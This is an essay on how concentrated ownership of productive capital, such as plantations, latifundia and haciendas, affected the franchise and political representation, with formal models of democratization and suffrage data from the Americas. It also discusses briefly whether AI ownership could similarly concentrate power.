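# How Concentrated Ownership of Productive Capital Reshaped Political Institutions, and What It Suggests About AI

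## The historical cases and the question about AI

Concentrated ownership of productive capital means that a small group of people holds most of the assets that produce goods and services. For most of recorded history the main such asset was farmland. In Roman Italy, on the Caribbean sugar islands, in the American South and in several other places, a few families owned most of the good land and, where the law allowed slavery, most of the people who worked it. Historians and economists study these societies partly to understand who could vote, who sat in the assemblies and whose interests the laws served. Some writers on artificial intelligence now draw on the same history because they expect AI systems and the data centres that run them to become a leading source of income and to have few owners.

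The question is whether ordinary citizens lose their say in government if a few people or firms come to own most of what produces income.

Few people dispute that large landowners usually held outsized power, but it is harder to tell what caused what. There are many historical examples of families that ruled because they owned land, and many of families that owned land because a ruler gave it to friends.

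### Terms

Productive capital means the assets that people use to produce goods and services, such as land, machines and data centres. It is narrower than wealth, which also includes things like palaces and jewels that produce nothing for sale. In slave societies, the law also treated human beings as productive capital.

The franchise means both the legal right to vote and the share of people who hold that right, and either can change without the other. In most British Caribbean colonies, a man needed only ten acres to qualify as a voter. But *The Transmission of Colonial Institutions* (Dippel 2013) recounts that sugar estates had absorbed the small farms by 1700, leaving so few qualified men that candidates rarely needed more than ten votes to win a seat. After emancipation in the 1830s, freed people bought small plots or squatted on abandoned land, and the electorate grew without any change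 in the voting rules.

De jure political power comes from the law, in the form of votes, seats and offices. De facto political power comes from wealth, organisation or force, whatever the law says. A tenant farmer with a vote has some de jure power, but a landlord who can watch him cast it and then evict him has a good deal of de facto power.

Broad political representation means that most adults can vote and that their votes affect who governs and which laws are passed. Almost no society before the twentieth century meets the first condition, because nearly all of them barred women from voting, so the older cases can only show movement towards or away from broad representation.

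### The cases

**Roman Italy.** In the second century BC wealthy Romans built up large estates in Italy, where slaves, many of them war captives, grew grain, grapes and olives or herded livestock. Latin writers later called such estates latifundia. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek history of the second century AD, the rich occupied public land, added their poorer neighbours' farms "partly by purchase and partly by force", and preferred slaves because the army could call up free labourers. Plutarch writes in *Life of Tiberius Gracchus* that they used fictitious names to get around the rules on renting public land. Both men wrote more than two centuries after the events. In 133 BC Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune elected by the common people, proposed to enforce an old limit of 500 jugera (about 330 acres) of public land per holder and to divide the rest among the poor. The poor who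 stood to gain were citizens with votes, which makes Rome useful for the question about AI despite its distance in time.

**The Caribbean sugar islands.** From the mid-1600s, the sugar islands consisted of little but plantations, large farms that grow a crop for export with coerced or tied labour. Barbados shows the change most sharply. English settlers there set up a House of Assembly in 1639, and sugar arrived in the early 1640s. Land then passed into fewer and fewer white hands, and some 30,000 landless Barbadians left between 1650 and 1680, according to Country Studies. *The Barbados Census of 1679 and the Legacies of Slavery* (Bennett and Ewen, 2025) reports that officials counted 2,943 property-holders on the island that year. Of these, 181 people, or 6 percent, claimed ownership of 20,572 enslaved Africans, 55 percent of everyone enslaved there. Because the assembly existed before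 land ownership became concentrated, one can at least ask how that concentration affected it.

**The US South.** Until 1865 enslaved people grew tobacco, rice, sugar and above all cotton for Southern landowners. Slave ownership was wider than in Barbados, but most white families owned no one. Macmillan's *The American Promise*, a textbook, puts about a quarter of the white population in slaveholding families; Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives almost a third. Only about 12 percent of slaveholders owned twenty or more people, the usual threshold for calling a farmer a planter, yet just over half of all enslaved people lived on planters' land. Macmillan's *Planters, Smallholding Yeomen, and Tenants* counts a fifth of slaveholding families as planters, which the census figures do not support. Its comparison of fortunes still gives an idea of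 the gap in wealth, with about $56,000 for the average planter family and $3,200 for a prosperous small farmer.

**The Spanish American hacienda.** From the sixteenth century, Spanish authorities in Mexico, Peru and elsewhere granted enormous tracts of land to a privileged few, often with a claim on the income of the native people who lived nearby. The resulting estates, or haciendas, raised grain and livestock, mostly for towns and mines, and many lasted into the twentieth century. Although large farms have little advantage over small ones in growing grain, the estates stayed large. In *Institutions, Factor Endowments, and Paths of Development in the New World*, Sokoloff and Engerman (2000) attribute this to the owners' rights over native tribute, which were hard to sell and tied to people who stayed where they were. In this case, political favour came before ownership. The landowning families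 then acted as the Spanish government's local representatives and kept their standing long after independence.

**Prussia.** East of the river Elbe, noble landowners known as Junkers ran large estates that grew rye and other crops. After Prussia abolished serfdom in the early nineteenth century, the estates relied on wage labourers, many of whom lived on the property under yearly contracts. From 1849 to 1918 Prussia elected its lower house under a system that sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid and gave each class equal weight, so a rich man's vote counted many times as much as a labourer's.

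**Chile.** Large estates in the central valley grew wheat and raised cattle with resident workers called inquilinos, who received a house and a plot of land in return for labour. This system lasted from colonial times until the land reforms of the 1960s and early 1970s. Chile held elections for most of the twentieth century, but until it introduced an official secret ballot in 1958, landlords could generally find out how their inquilinos had voted.

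### Why slavery is a special case

Among these societies, the slave colonies had the most concentrated ownership and the fewest voters. This correlation doesn't show that concentration destroys representation, because much of it is true by definition. The law classed enslaved people as property and so denied them the vote. Enslaved people in Barbados in 1679 had never had a vote in the colony, so concentration could not have taken it from them.

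The money involved gives a sense of how literally slaveholders treated people as capital. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) describes the loss of slave wealth after the American Civil War as one of the largest compressions of wealth in history. This loss came from emancipation, which ended people's legal status as property, rather than from wartime destruction.

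The group to watch is the free non-owners, who had some legal standing to lose while others owned the productive capital. In Rome they were the small farmers. In Barbados many of them left, so we can learn less about them from the island's later politics. The US South offers more evidence because by the 1850s nearly all adult white men there could vote and most of them owned no slaves. We can therefore test whether they used their votes against the planters, or could have. Freed people after emancipation belong to the same group, though they often had much less protection. The Prussian and Chilean estates are also useful because landlords there dominated workers they did not own.

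### Blocked, removed, captured

"Losing a say in government" can mean at least three different things, and writers on both history and AI tend to run them together.

Representation is **blocked** when it never arises. Laws throughout Spanish America once required citizens, and therefore voters, to own a substantial amount of land. After independence, constitutions replaced this requirement with tests of literacy and economic standing. In Barbados, according to the University of Victoria, property qualifications kept plantation owners dominant in the House of Assembly, and universal adult suffrage came only in 1951.

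Representation is **removed** when people have it and then lose it. Black men in the US South gained the vote after the Civil War, and from about 1890 Southern states took it from most of them with poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices. Between 1854 and 1877, eleven of the fourteen British Caribbean colonies with elected parliaments voted to abolish them or to let the colonial administration appoint a majority of members. Jamaica's assembly did so after the Morant Bay Rebellion of 1865 because, according to Thomas (2025), it believed it could no longer maintain order. By 13 March 1866 the House of Lords was debating a bill to give the island what its mover called "an entirely new political Constitution" (Hansard). The rebellion may well explain Jamaica's timing, but not the decisions of colonies that had already acted in the 1850s. Dippel's explanation, which covers more of the colonies,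 is that freed people were buying land, registering to vote and unseating incumbents, and planters preferred rule by a London-appointed governor to the prospect of a permanent Black majority.

Dippel's figures suggest that ordinary people lost out when these assemblies closed, even if planters had dominated them. Some historians have thought direct colonial rule was better for the poor because it ended the planters' assemblies, but public spending fell after the change, and spending on education fell most. Twenty years later, more than 80 percent of the appointed legislators still came from families that had sat in the old elected parliaments. The planters had given up de jure power but kept, and perhaps strengthened, their de facto power.

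Representation is **captured** when elections and parliaments continue but no longer constrain the owners. Chile before 1958 fits fairly well, since inquilinos voted but their landlords controlled their votes. Many people who worry about AI have this outcome in mind. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) forecasts that AI may concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands until only a façade of democracy remains. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a future in which law, elections and the threat of strikes persist on paper but no longer check anyone.

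The difference affects what evidence is available. A blocked or removed franchise is recorded in statutes and voter rolls. Capture mostly isn't, so researchers have to infer it from who holds office, how dependants vote and what the laws do to wages, land and taxes. Cases in which the vote never spread are weak guides to how AI would affect today's democracies, which already have broad representation. The cases of removal and capture are better guides.

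### The argument about AI

Owners have always needed workers to farm the land or run the factory, soldiers to defend it, and officials to collect the taxes. These people could strike, desert or drag their feet, which gave them some leverage under almost any constitution. Industrialisation seems to have increased that leverage by making educated workers more valuable and better able to bargain, according to Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed*. If AI systems and robots came to do most of this work, owners would need few workers and might have less reason to share power, which is the core of the argument in Carvalho (2025), *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. It is uncertain that owners will be few. Carvalho allows that advanced AI could turn out cheap to build and run, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world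 GDP. But workers could lose their leverage even with dozens of competing AI firms, provided that most citizens lived by their labour and owned little of the capital that replaced it. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* makes much the same point about gains that shift between firms without ever reaching workers. The plantations are not a direct guide to a future with AI, however, because planters and hacienda owners were desperate for workers and kept power from them largely for that reason.

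Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and none settles it alone. Researchers use formal models to work out when an elite would choose to share power. Comparisons between countries set sugar colonies beside regions of family farms, though Engerman and Sokoloff (2002), in *Factor Endowments, Inequality, and Paths of Development among New World Economies*, concede that generalising across so many societies "could well seem breathtaking, if not reckless". Ancient writers left a narrative of Rome but almost no numbers. Election returns and lists of legislators show who voted and who held seats, and statistical studies test whether the effects outlived the estates. In reversals such as emancipation, revolution and land reform, ownership changed hands within a few years, and politics sometimes changed too. For AI, the evidence so far consists of economic models and early data on who owns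 the chips, the data centres and the firms.

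## Theories linking ownership to political power

Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations for why large landowners, who had obvious reasons to want control of the government, ever gave up some of that control, and why giving it up often changed so little. Most of these explanations are formal models. A model can't show what happened in Barbados or Prussia, but its author has to state each assumption, so readers can ask whether those assumptions held there.

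Much of this work builds on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book on dictatorship and democracy, they divide society into a small elite and a larger body of citizens. They assume that each group judges a political system mainly by how it benefits from it, and they define political power as a group's ability to get the policies it prefers despite opposition. They accept that political power can also be a source of wealth, but in their models they mostly take the division of property as given and work out the political consequences.

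### Sharing the vote to prevent a revolt

Britain widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich elite extended the vote because it feared a revolution and had no other believable way to promise concessions, even though the new voters were likely to tax it.

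The model has two classes, and the poor are the majority. The rich run the government and set a tax, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone. The poor can't vote but can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, and the rich lose everything they have. It also permanently destroys part of the economy. The threat of revolt varies over time because the poor can organise only in some periods.

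The condition under which revolt pays is short. Let θ be the share of all income that goes to the rich, and μ the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, and with no help from the rich, the poor live on 1 − θ of total income. After a revolt they live on 1 − μ of it. The same number of people divide the total in both cases, so revolt pays when 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which means when **θ > μ**. (This is the notation in Acemoglu's later lectures; in the 2000 paper μ stands for the share that survives.)

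In a society where the rich receive 60 percent of income (θ = 0.6) and a revolt would destroy half of all income (μ = 0.5), the poor receive 40 of every 100 units. They would have 50 after a revolt, so they would gain a quarter by revolting. If instead θ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, the poor receive only 20 units and would have 10 after a revolt. The second society is much more unequal, but its rulers are safer because a revolt would destroy most of its income.

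In the first society, the rich could offer to raise taxes on themselves this year, but everyone knows they can cut taxes again once the danger passes. Acemoglu's (2024) MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, give formulas for how much such a promise is worth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the rich are a tenth of the population, that a tax at rate τ wastes τ²/2 of total income, and that people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The poor would then choose a tax of about 56 percent. If that tax were permanent, it would raise their income from 40 units to about 54, more than the 50 they would get by revolting.

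But suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten. The rich will pay the tax only in those years, so their promise is worth about as much to the poor as a steady 43 units, and the poor revolt. With these numbers, promises alone would prevent a revolt only if the poor could threaten one in roughly seven years out of ten.

Giving the poor the vote solves this, because a poor majority can then set the tax every year, including years in which it could not have organised a revolt. The rich fall from 60 units to about 31, which is still better than losing everything. In this literature's terms, the franchise turns de facto power, which may be temporary, into lasting de jure power.

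In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, if the poor are organised well enough to threaten the elite nearly all the time, promises of redistribution become believable and the elite has no need to extend the vote. They suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, built a welfare state.

Acemoglu's lectures extend the model so that the rich can also pay for repression. It then predicts that democracy will emerge at middling levels of inequality. When inequality is low, the poor gain too little from revolt to attempt it. When it is very high, a poor majority would vote for such heavy taxes that the rich prefer to pay for soldiers. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) adds that the elite may also try to retake power in a coup, so very unequal societies may swing between democracy and dictatorship.

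In this invented example, the outcome depends heavily on the cost of repression. If a threat comes in one year out of ten, the rich need soldiers only in that year, while democracy costs them money every year. Even if repression used up their whole income each time, they would have about 49 units if they never shared the vote and about 31 if they did. In this model, the vote spreads only if threats come often enough to make repression expensive but not so often that promises become believable, which is a fairly narrow range, at least with these numbers.

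For a slave colony or an estate economy, where θ, the share of income that goes to the rich, is very high, the model predicts repression and the rich blocking any extension of the vote. That fits most of the cases. But ownership enters the model only through θ, so the model would predict the same for a country of rich bankers with the same θ.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the poor will revolt if they would gain from it. A person who stays at home while others fight runs no risk and may still share in the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that the rebels can exclude from the gains anyone who didn't join. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that they infer what a group will do from what would benefit it, which he considers an old mistake in social science. It seems best to read θ > μ as a necessary but not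 sufficient condition for revolt. Estate workers who were watched by an overseer, and often lived miles from the next estate, could meet it for generations without rebelling.

There is some evidence that people wanted the vote for material reasons. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartist movement of British workers seeking the vote, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". But Acemoglu and Robinson think their account describes the enfranchisement of men better than that of women.

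### Keeping power after the vote has spread

The franchise theory assumes that poor voters get the taxes they want once they have a majority. But planter families kept their seats after the Caribbean assemblies closed, and Chilean landlords controlled their tenants' votes, which suggests that a change in the law may not give poor voters that much power. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) drops the assumption, and its model lets owners respond to democracy by working harder to get around it.

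Their model has a fixed number of landowners and a large population of workers. The two sides disagree about wages. Under competitive labour markets, landowners bid against each other for workers. Under labour repression they use the law to push the wage down to what a worker could earn alone, in small-scale production. The model rules out slavery, so workers can always leave for that poorer alternative. Total output is the same in both systems, and the conflict is only about who gets it. Each period runs as follows:

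1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on de facto power, for example on lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries.
2. Chance determines how well the citizens manage to organise. If the country is a democracy, they get a fixed amount of extra power on top.
3. The side with more power chooses the labour rules for this period and the political system for the next one.
4. People work, landowners pay wages, and the next period begins.

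The landowners' power is φ times their total spending, where φ is the power they gain per unit of money spent. The citizens' power is ω, which reflects their luck in organising, plus η if the country is a democracy. The landowners win if their power is at least as great as the citizens'.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, only landowners spend to gain political power, because there are few of them. Suppose labour repression is worth 1,000 units a year to landowners as a group, and each unit of spending raises their chance of winning by five percentage points. The group then gains 50 units for each unit spent. If there are 20 landowners, the one who spends gets 2.5 units back, so spending is worthwhile. If there are 200, the one who spends gets back only a quarter of a unit and will leave it to the others. A worker among millions gets back almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that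 owners are more likely to dominate when there are fewer of them, when cheap labour is worth more to them, and when they care more about the future. A single owner would have no free-rider problem, but Acemoglu and Robinson include diminishing returns to land partly to stop one person from ending up with all of it.

When the country becomes a democracy, each landowner still spends until the last unit of money brings in one unit of expected gain. Winning brings the same gain in both systems, a period of cheap labour and a start to the next period without democracy. The landowners therefore aim for the same odds as before and spend enough to offset the power the citizens have gained. If democracy gives the citizens η extra units of power and one unit of money buys φ units of power, each of the M landowners spends η/(φM) more. For example, if the citizens gain 10 units of power, one unit of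 money buys one unit of power, and there are 20 landowners, each spends half a unit more.

In the model, a change in the political system leaves low wages enforced by law exactly as likely as before, a result called invariance. Landowners still dislike democracy because it costs them more to get their way. The model also implies that a moderately stronger democracy makes landowners more likely to win, because they have more to lose and so spend more. If the citizens' advantage becomes large enough, however, landowners may stop spending and democracy can become permanent.

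Invariance depends on some convenient assumptions, as the paper notes. One is that money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If a free press or honest courts make bribery and violence less effective in a democracy, landowners offset only part of the change. Each system then tends to last, though the country still switches between them from time to time. The same happens if landowners who regain power need time to undo the labour laws.

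The third version comes closest to capture in the sense used earlier. It assumes that abolishing elections takes more power than bending economic policy, so elections may survive for a long time while the landowners usually decide the labour rules. Labour repression is even more likely under democracy than without it, because landowners in a democracy also spend on power for the chance to end democracy. The workers are worse off economically and support democracy only because the model assumes that they value it for its own sake. This extreme result depends on a particular assumption about how the citizens' luck is distributed. Without that assumption, Acemoglu and Robinson's model can also produce a milder result, in which owners sometimes win under democracy but no more often than they would without democracy.

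The model also suggests what would break the pattern. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, expect owners to offset a reform that leaves the same people in place with the same source of income, such as a new voting law by itself. The law is more likely to succeed if the state also limits private violence and party capture, or if workers gain better jobs elsewhere, which reduces what landowners can earn from holding wages down.

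The paper's main example is the US South after the Civil War, and it states that its case studies are not a test. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues offer broader evidence, finding that democracy does not lower inequality across the board. According to Acemoglu's lectures, democracies collect more tax, but their effect on inequality is much smaller or absent. Captured democracy would explain this, but so would two other mechanisms the lectures list. The middle class may vote the benefits to itself, or new opportunities may make some members of a formerly excluded group rich.

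The model is less convincing about ordinary people because its citizens never choose to invest in political power. Trade unions and mass parties appear only as luck or as part of the fixed advantage that democracy gives citizens, although forming a union is the same kind of investment in de facto power that the landowners make. The lectures include a version with a limited number of citizens who can also invest, but only the smaller of the two groups does. This justifies the assumption that citizens don't invest mathematically, but it doesn't explain why unions have existed.

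Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, treats both theories as examples of one loop. De jure and de facto power together determine the economic rules. Those rules determine who is wealthy in the next round, and therefore who holds de facto power. He says that such a loop can keep a society from changing but doesn't have to.

### Competition between rich groups

Both models treat the elite as one group with one interest. Several other scholars think the vote spread because rich people disagreed with each other.

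Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that an elite may extend the vote even when it faces no threat. When few people can vote, a politician can win by handing out favours to particular voters, and the members of the elite who are left out pay for them. When many people can vote, there are too many voters to win over with individual favours, so politicians have to compete with programmes that help nearly everyone, such as clean water. If these programmes are valuable enough, a majority of the elite is better off with more voters. Lizzeri and Persico think public spending and party competition in nineteenth-century Britain fit this account.

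In the franchise theory, the rich fear that the poor will use the vote to take their property. Ansell and Samuels argue instead, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, that people who have recently become rich fear losing their property to the old elite because they have no say in government, and that the vote protects them.

The model has two sectors, agriculture and industry, and three groups. The landed elite governs and owns most of the land. The bourgeoisie, meaning factory owners and other newly prosperous people, takes most of the income from industry. The masses get little from either sector. The landed elite can tax the other groups and keep the proceeds. It moves first, choosing whether to grant the bourgeoisie a share in government. If it refuses, the bourgeoisie can submit or rebel. Both sides suffer losses in a rebellion, and the bourgeoisie is more likely to win the richer it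 is compared with the elite.

Ansell and Samuels predict that land inequality holds democracy back while income inequality helps to bring it about, and they report regressions that mostly support this. If land becomes more concentrated and nothing else changes, the landed elite is richer and more likely to win a fight, and the bourgeoisie has less income to protect, so the vote is less likely to spread. If industry grows, overall income inequality rises because the gap between factory owners and the poor widens. But the factory owners also have more to lose under the old regime and a better chance of defeating it, and the landed elite may concede without a fight. Acemoglu and Robinson do not distinguish between these kinds of inequality.

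The elite-competition account also makes different assumptions about dictatorship. In *An Elite-Competition Model of Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) criticize rival models for assuming that autocracies do not tax or confiscate, and that a group's wealth does not affect whether it wins a political struggle. The criticism seems fair for the franchise model, where the poor always win a revolt however little they own.

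Their historical examples are less persuasive. They compare China in 1880, where income was very equal (a Gini coefficient of 0.24), with the United Kingdom in 1867 (0.51), which passed a major reform act that year. The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. The figures are also rough. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper gives 0.627 for England and Wales in 1871, four years later.

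This theory has rather bleak implications for free people who own little. In its basic form, the masses do nothing. The bourgeoisie prefers a partial democracy that protects its property and keeps taxes low, and supports votes for everyone mainly when it needs help to win. Where no second rich group exists, as on an island that grew only sugar, nobody in the model has both the means and the motive to challenge the landowners.

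### Scarce labour and assets that can't move

The theories so far concern how rich the owners are. An older group of theories concerns what they own and whether they can find people to work it.

The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but not all three. If a family can grow ten sacks of grain on an empty plot, an estate owner with similar land has to pay the family at least ten sacks to attract it, which leaves nothing for the owner. Landowners can live off rent if land is scarce, because families without plots will accept less than they produce, or if the law ties families to the estate. Domar therefore expected serfdom or slavery where land was plentiful and workers were few. His main case was Russia, where the state bound peasants to the land as the territory expanded.

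Labour scarcity explains why landowners want to coerce workers, but they need the government's support to do it. Domar recognised that western Europe was difficult to explain by scarcity alone, because serfdom declined there even though the Black Death of the fourteenth century had made workers very scarce.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers a way to reconcile these cases. In its model, an employer can spend money on force, which makes it worse for a worker to refuse the job, and can also pay for results. Scarce labour has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so the employer wants more effort from each of them and spends more on force. It also improves workers' alternatives, such as work in a town or for another employer, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Which effect is stronger depends on the place. After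 the Black Death, workers in western Europe often had somewhere else to go, while enslaved people on small sugar islands mostly did not.

An owner who pays the market wage needs the state to protect his property and perhaps to keep taxes low. An owner who relies on tied labour also needs courts that enforce the ties and police who bring runaways back, and he can't let the workers choose the judges or the legislature. We would therefore expect owners who depend on coercion to resist a wide franchise more strongly than owners of equally large estates who hire freely. Similarly, owners in the 2008 persistence model spend more on politics when workers' alternatives are poor.

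The political scientist Carles Boix, whose work Ansell and Samuels summarise, agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that elites fear redistribution. But he expects democracy to become steadily more likely as inequality falls, rather than peaking at middling inequality. He also argues that the type of asset matters. If moving a factory abroad costs its owner 15 percent of its value, a government that tries to take 40 percent will drive factories away, so voters have reason to keep the tax low and the owner has less to fear from them. Land can't be moved, so its owner can avoid a high tax only by defeating it politically. Landed elites should therefore resist democracy harder than merchants or financiers with the same income.

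Slave property is an awkward case for this theory. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) cite the historian Gavin Wright's point that slaves were a mobile asset, so Southern planters had little reason to support local roads and other public works. By Boix's reasoning, owners of mobile assets should not have worried much about voters. But planters could move enslaved people only to places where the law still treated them as property. Mobility protects an owner from voters only if he can move the asset beyond the reach of their decisions, and abolition by a national government left Southern slaveholders few such places.

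### What would tell the theories apart

All of these accounts fit the fact that societies with large estates had few voters, but they predict different outcomes when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Revolt theory | Persistence theory | Elite competition | Labour and assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land becomes more concentrated | Vote more likely at first, then less | Owners win more often, with or without elections | Vote less likely | Vote less likely |
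| Industry creates a new rich group | Same as for land | No direct prediction | Vote more likely | Unclear: more inequality, but more mobile assets |
| Workers gain better jobs off the estates | Less reason to revolt | Owners spend less on politics | Vote more likely if industry provides the jobs | Less coercion |
| The vote spreads | Taxes and transfers to the poor rise | Owners' political spending rises and labour rules change little | Property gets better protection and public services grow | Depends on whether coercion also ends |

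The second row best distinguishes the revolt theory from the elite-competition theory. If new industrial wealth has the same effect on the franchise as more concentrated land, Ansell and Samuels are wrong. If the two have opposite effects, that counts against any theory that uses a single measure of inequality.

The timing of reforms should also help test the theory, but it has proved difficult to use. According to Acemoglu's lectures, Aidt and Jensen (2012) tested whether European countries gave the vote to a larger share of adults when they faced a greater threat of revolution. Because unrest and reform might share a cause, they used events in neighbouring countries to predict the threat at home. This method works only if news of those events affected reform solely through fear of revolution, and the news could just as well have persuaded some people that democracy was a good idea. Acemoglu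 himself concludes that some evidence fits the theory and that much remains to be done.

Britain and Sweden show why the two explanations are hard to separate. Acemoglu and Robinson count both among the countries where the threat of revolution was the major reason for extending the vote to poorer people. Ansell and Samuels cite both as countries where inequality rose with a growing middle class before the vote spread. The threat of revolution and the rise in inequality came in the same decades, so the dates of the reforms can't settle which mattered more. It would be more informative to know whether each reform gave the vote to people who could riot or to people who had just become rich.

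The persistence theory predicts that reform will have little visible effect, so it needs a different sort of evidence. If labour laws stay the same after the vote spreads, landowners might be bribing the legislature, or new voters might care more about religion or national independence than about wages. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that owners' spending and organisation increased just after the reform, which is hard to find because people who bribe legislators or hire gunmen rarely keep public records of what they do.

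## Comparisons between countries

Researchers usually look to the Americas to test whether societies with concentrated ownership gave fewer people the vote. European states founded colonies there on land that varied widely, and by the mid-nineteenth century most of the resulting countries held some kind of elections. *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* (Engerman and Sokoloff, 2005) compares their voting rules and turnout from the 1780s to 1940.

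Engerman and Sokoloff start with soils and native populations. In the Caribbean and Brazil, the soil and climate suited sugar and other crops that large slave plantations could grow most cheaply. Much of Spanish America had a large native population when the Spanish arrived, and the authorities gave a small elite claims on land, native labour and minerals. Argentina, Uruguay and Costa Rica were also Spanish colonies but followed this pattern less closely. The northern part of North America had fewer native people, and its land suited grain and livestock, which families could raise without a large workforce. Engerman and Sokoloff think that the more wealth an elite held, the better it could write laws to suit itself, and that those laws then kept the society unequal.

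### Who voted

Voting rules were fairly similar at first. On the eve of the American Revolution, all thirteen British mainland colonies required voters to own property, much as the sugar islands and the Spanish towns did. These rules shut out very different numbers of people, though, because land was spread much more evenly in some places than in others. Scholars estimate that about half of adult white men in the new United States could vote in 1787, while few men on the sugar islands had enough land to qualify.

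By the mid-1800s the rules had diverged as well. These are Engerman and Sokoloff's figures for the share of the whole population that voted:

| Country | Year | Wealth test | Literacy test | Share voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1850 | No | No | 12.9% |
| Canada | 1867 | Yes | No | 7.7% |
| Chile | 1869 | Yes | Yes | 1.6% |
| Barbados | 1857 | Yes | No information | 1.0% |
| Jamaica | 1863 | Yes | No information | 0.3% |
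| Ecuador | 1856 | Yes | Yes | 0.1% |

The whole population includes women, children and, in the United States, enslaved people. Even if every man in a country had voted, voters would have made up only about a quarter of the population, so the American figure is higher than it looks.

Wealth tests alone don't explain the gaps in voting between countries. Canada still had a wealth test in 1878, when 12.9 percent of its people voted, the same share as in the United States in 1850. Such a test excludes few people where most families own a farm, but nearly everyone where most own nothing.

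Literacy tests played a larger part in restricting the vote in Latin America. Almost every country there made reading and writing a condition of citizenship, and therefore of voting, in its first constitution or soon afterwards. About 18 percent of Chileans aged seven and over were literate in 1865, and about 16 percent of Brazilians in 1872, compared with 80 percent of Americans aged ten and over in 1870. Chile kept its test until 1970 and Brazil until 1988. Engerman and Sokoloff suggest that the tests may also have discouraged elites from paying for public schools, since schooling would have made more people eligible to vote.

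Two reforms show that voting rules, and not just a lack of interest, had kept participation low. In 1874 Chile stopped asking literate men to prove their wealth or income, and the registered share of the population more than tripled within a few years. In 1912 Argentina introduced a secret ballot and made voting compulsory for men. Turnout rose three- or fourfold, and the party that had long dominated the country lost the presidency. Observers usually credit these changes mostly to the secret ballot and the additional polling places.

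Latin American countries with a reputation for equality were also the first to broaden voting. In Uruguay, 13.8 percent of people voted in 1920, and in Costa Rica 10.6 percent did in 1919, compared with 4.4 percent in Chile in 1920 and 2.4 percent in Brazil in 1914.

The weak point here is that Engerman and Sokoloff infer land and income inequality from crops, native populations and what historians generally believe, and don't measure it in any of these countries. They call their Latin American comparison "but a weak test" of the hypothesis. They also speak of "equality or homogeneity", which combines wealth with race and ethnicity. An elite that excluded poor people because they were poor would therefore look the same in the table as one that excluded them because they were Black or native.

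The table also shows how many people voted but not how freely. Engerman and Sokoloff classify Chile's ballot as secret from 1869, although landlords could check their tenants' votes until 1958.

### How unequal was colonial Latin America?

Some economic historians dispute the starting point. In a VoxEU column, Jeffrey Williamson estimates that the Gini coefficient of income in Latin America rose from 0.36 to a peak of 0.58 in the 1790s, just before independence, then fell to about 0.46 by 1870. He thinks independence was the main reason for the fall. On these figures, Latin America in 1870 was less unequal than Ansell and Samuels estimate the United Kingdom was when it widened the vote in 1867.

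John Coatsworth, a historian of Latin America, argues that the region's weak institutions came from the way a weak empire adapted Spanish and Portuguese practices, not from colonial inequality. But he thinks inequality mattered after independence, because it affected how hard elites resisted reform.

Because no income surveys exist for the period, Williamson's numbers are predictions and can't settle the matter. They partly support Engerman and Sokoloff's account, because they put the peak of inequality just before the new countries wrote their first constitutions. But they are hard to reconcile with extreme inequality that began with the conquest and persisted. If Williamson is right, Latin American elites kept voting rights restricted for decades while income inequality was falling.

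### Offering the vote to attract settlers

Engerman and Sokoloff have a second explanation, which doesn't depend on inequality. A state with plenty of land and few people needs settlers. More settlers mean cheaper labour, higher land prices and more tax revenue, all of which benefit existing property owners. If migrants want the vote, offering it is an inexpensive way to attract them. Neighbouring states then have to match the offer or lose people.

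The order in which American states dropped their tests fits this account. Vermont joined the Union in 1791 and Kentucky in 1792, both without any economic test for voters. None of the states that joined later kept a meaningful property test, and few had a tax requirement that excluded many people, though Louisiana was the main exception. Most of the older states took much longer and had bitter political fights over the change. Virginia kept its property test until 1850, and North Carolina kept one for some offices until 1856.

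Some frontier states openly courted immigrants. In 1848 Wisconsin, which two years later had the highest proportion of foreign-born residents of any state, made it easier for immigrants to vote, and Michigan and Indiana soon followed. Michigan also told its immigration commissioner to spend half his time in New York and half in Stuttgart. At least some of the migrants cared about the vote. One German settler wrote home about voting for Ulysses Grant and feeling proud to be an American citizen.

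Another possible explanation is that Congress pushed new states towards a wide franchise, but until 1811 it required voters in the territories to own land, and it relaxed the rule because too few residents could meet it. The historian Chilton Williamson suggested that a property test was hard to apply on the frontier because people often had no clear title to their land. Frontier farmers also tended to have similar amounts of wealth, which made it awkward to draw a line between them. Engerman and Sokoloff accept that several of these causes may have contributed.

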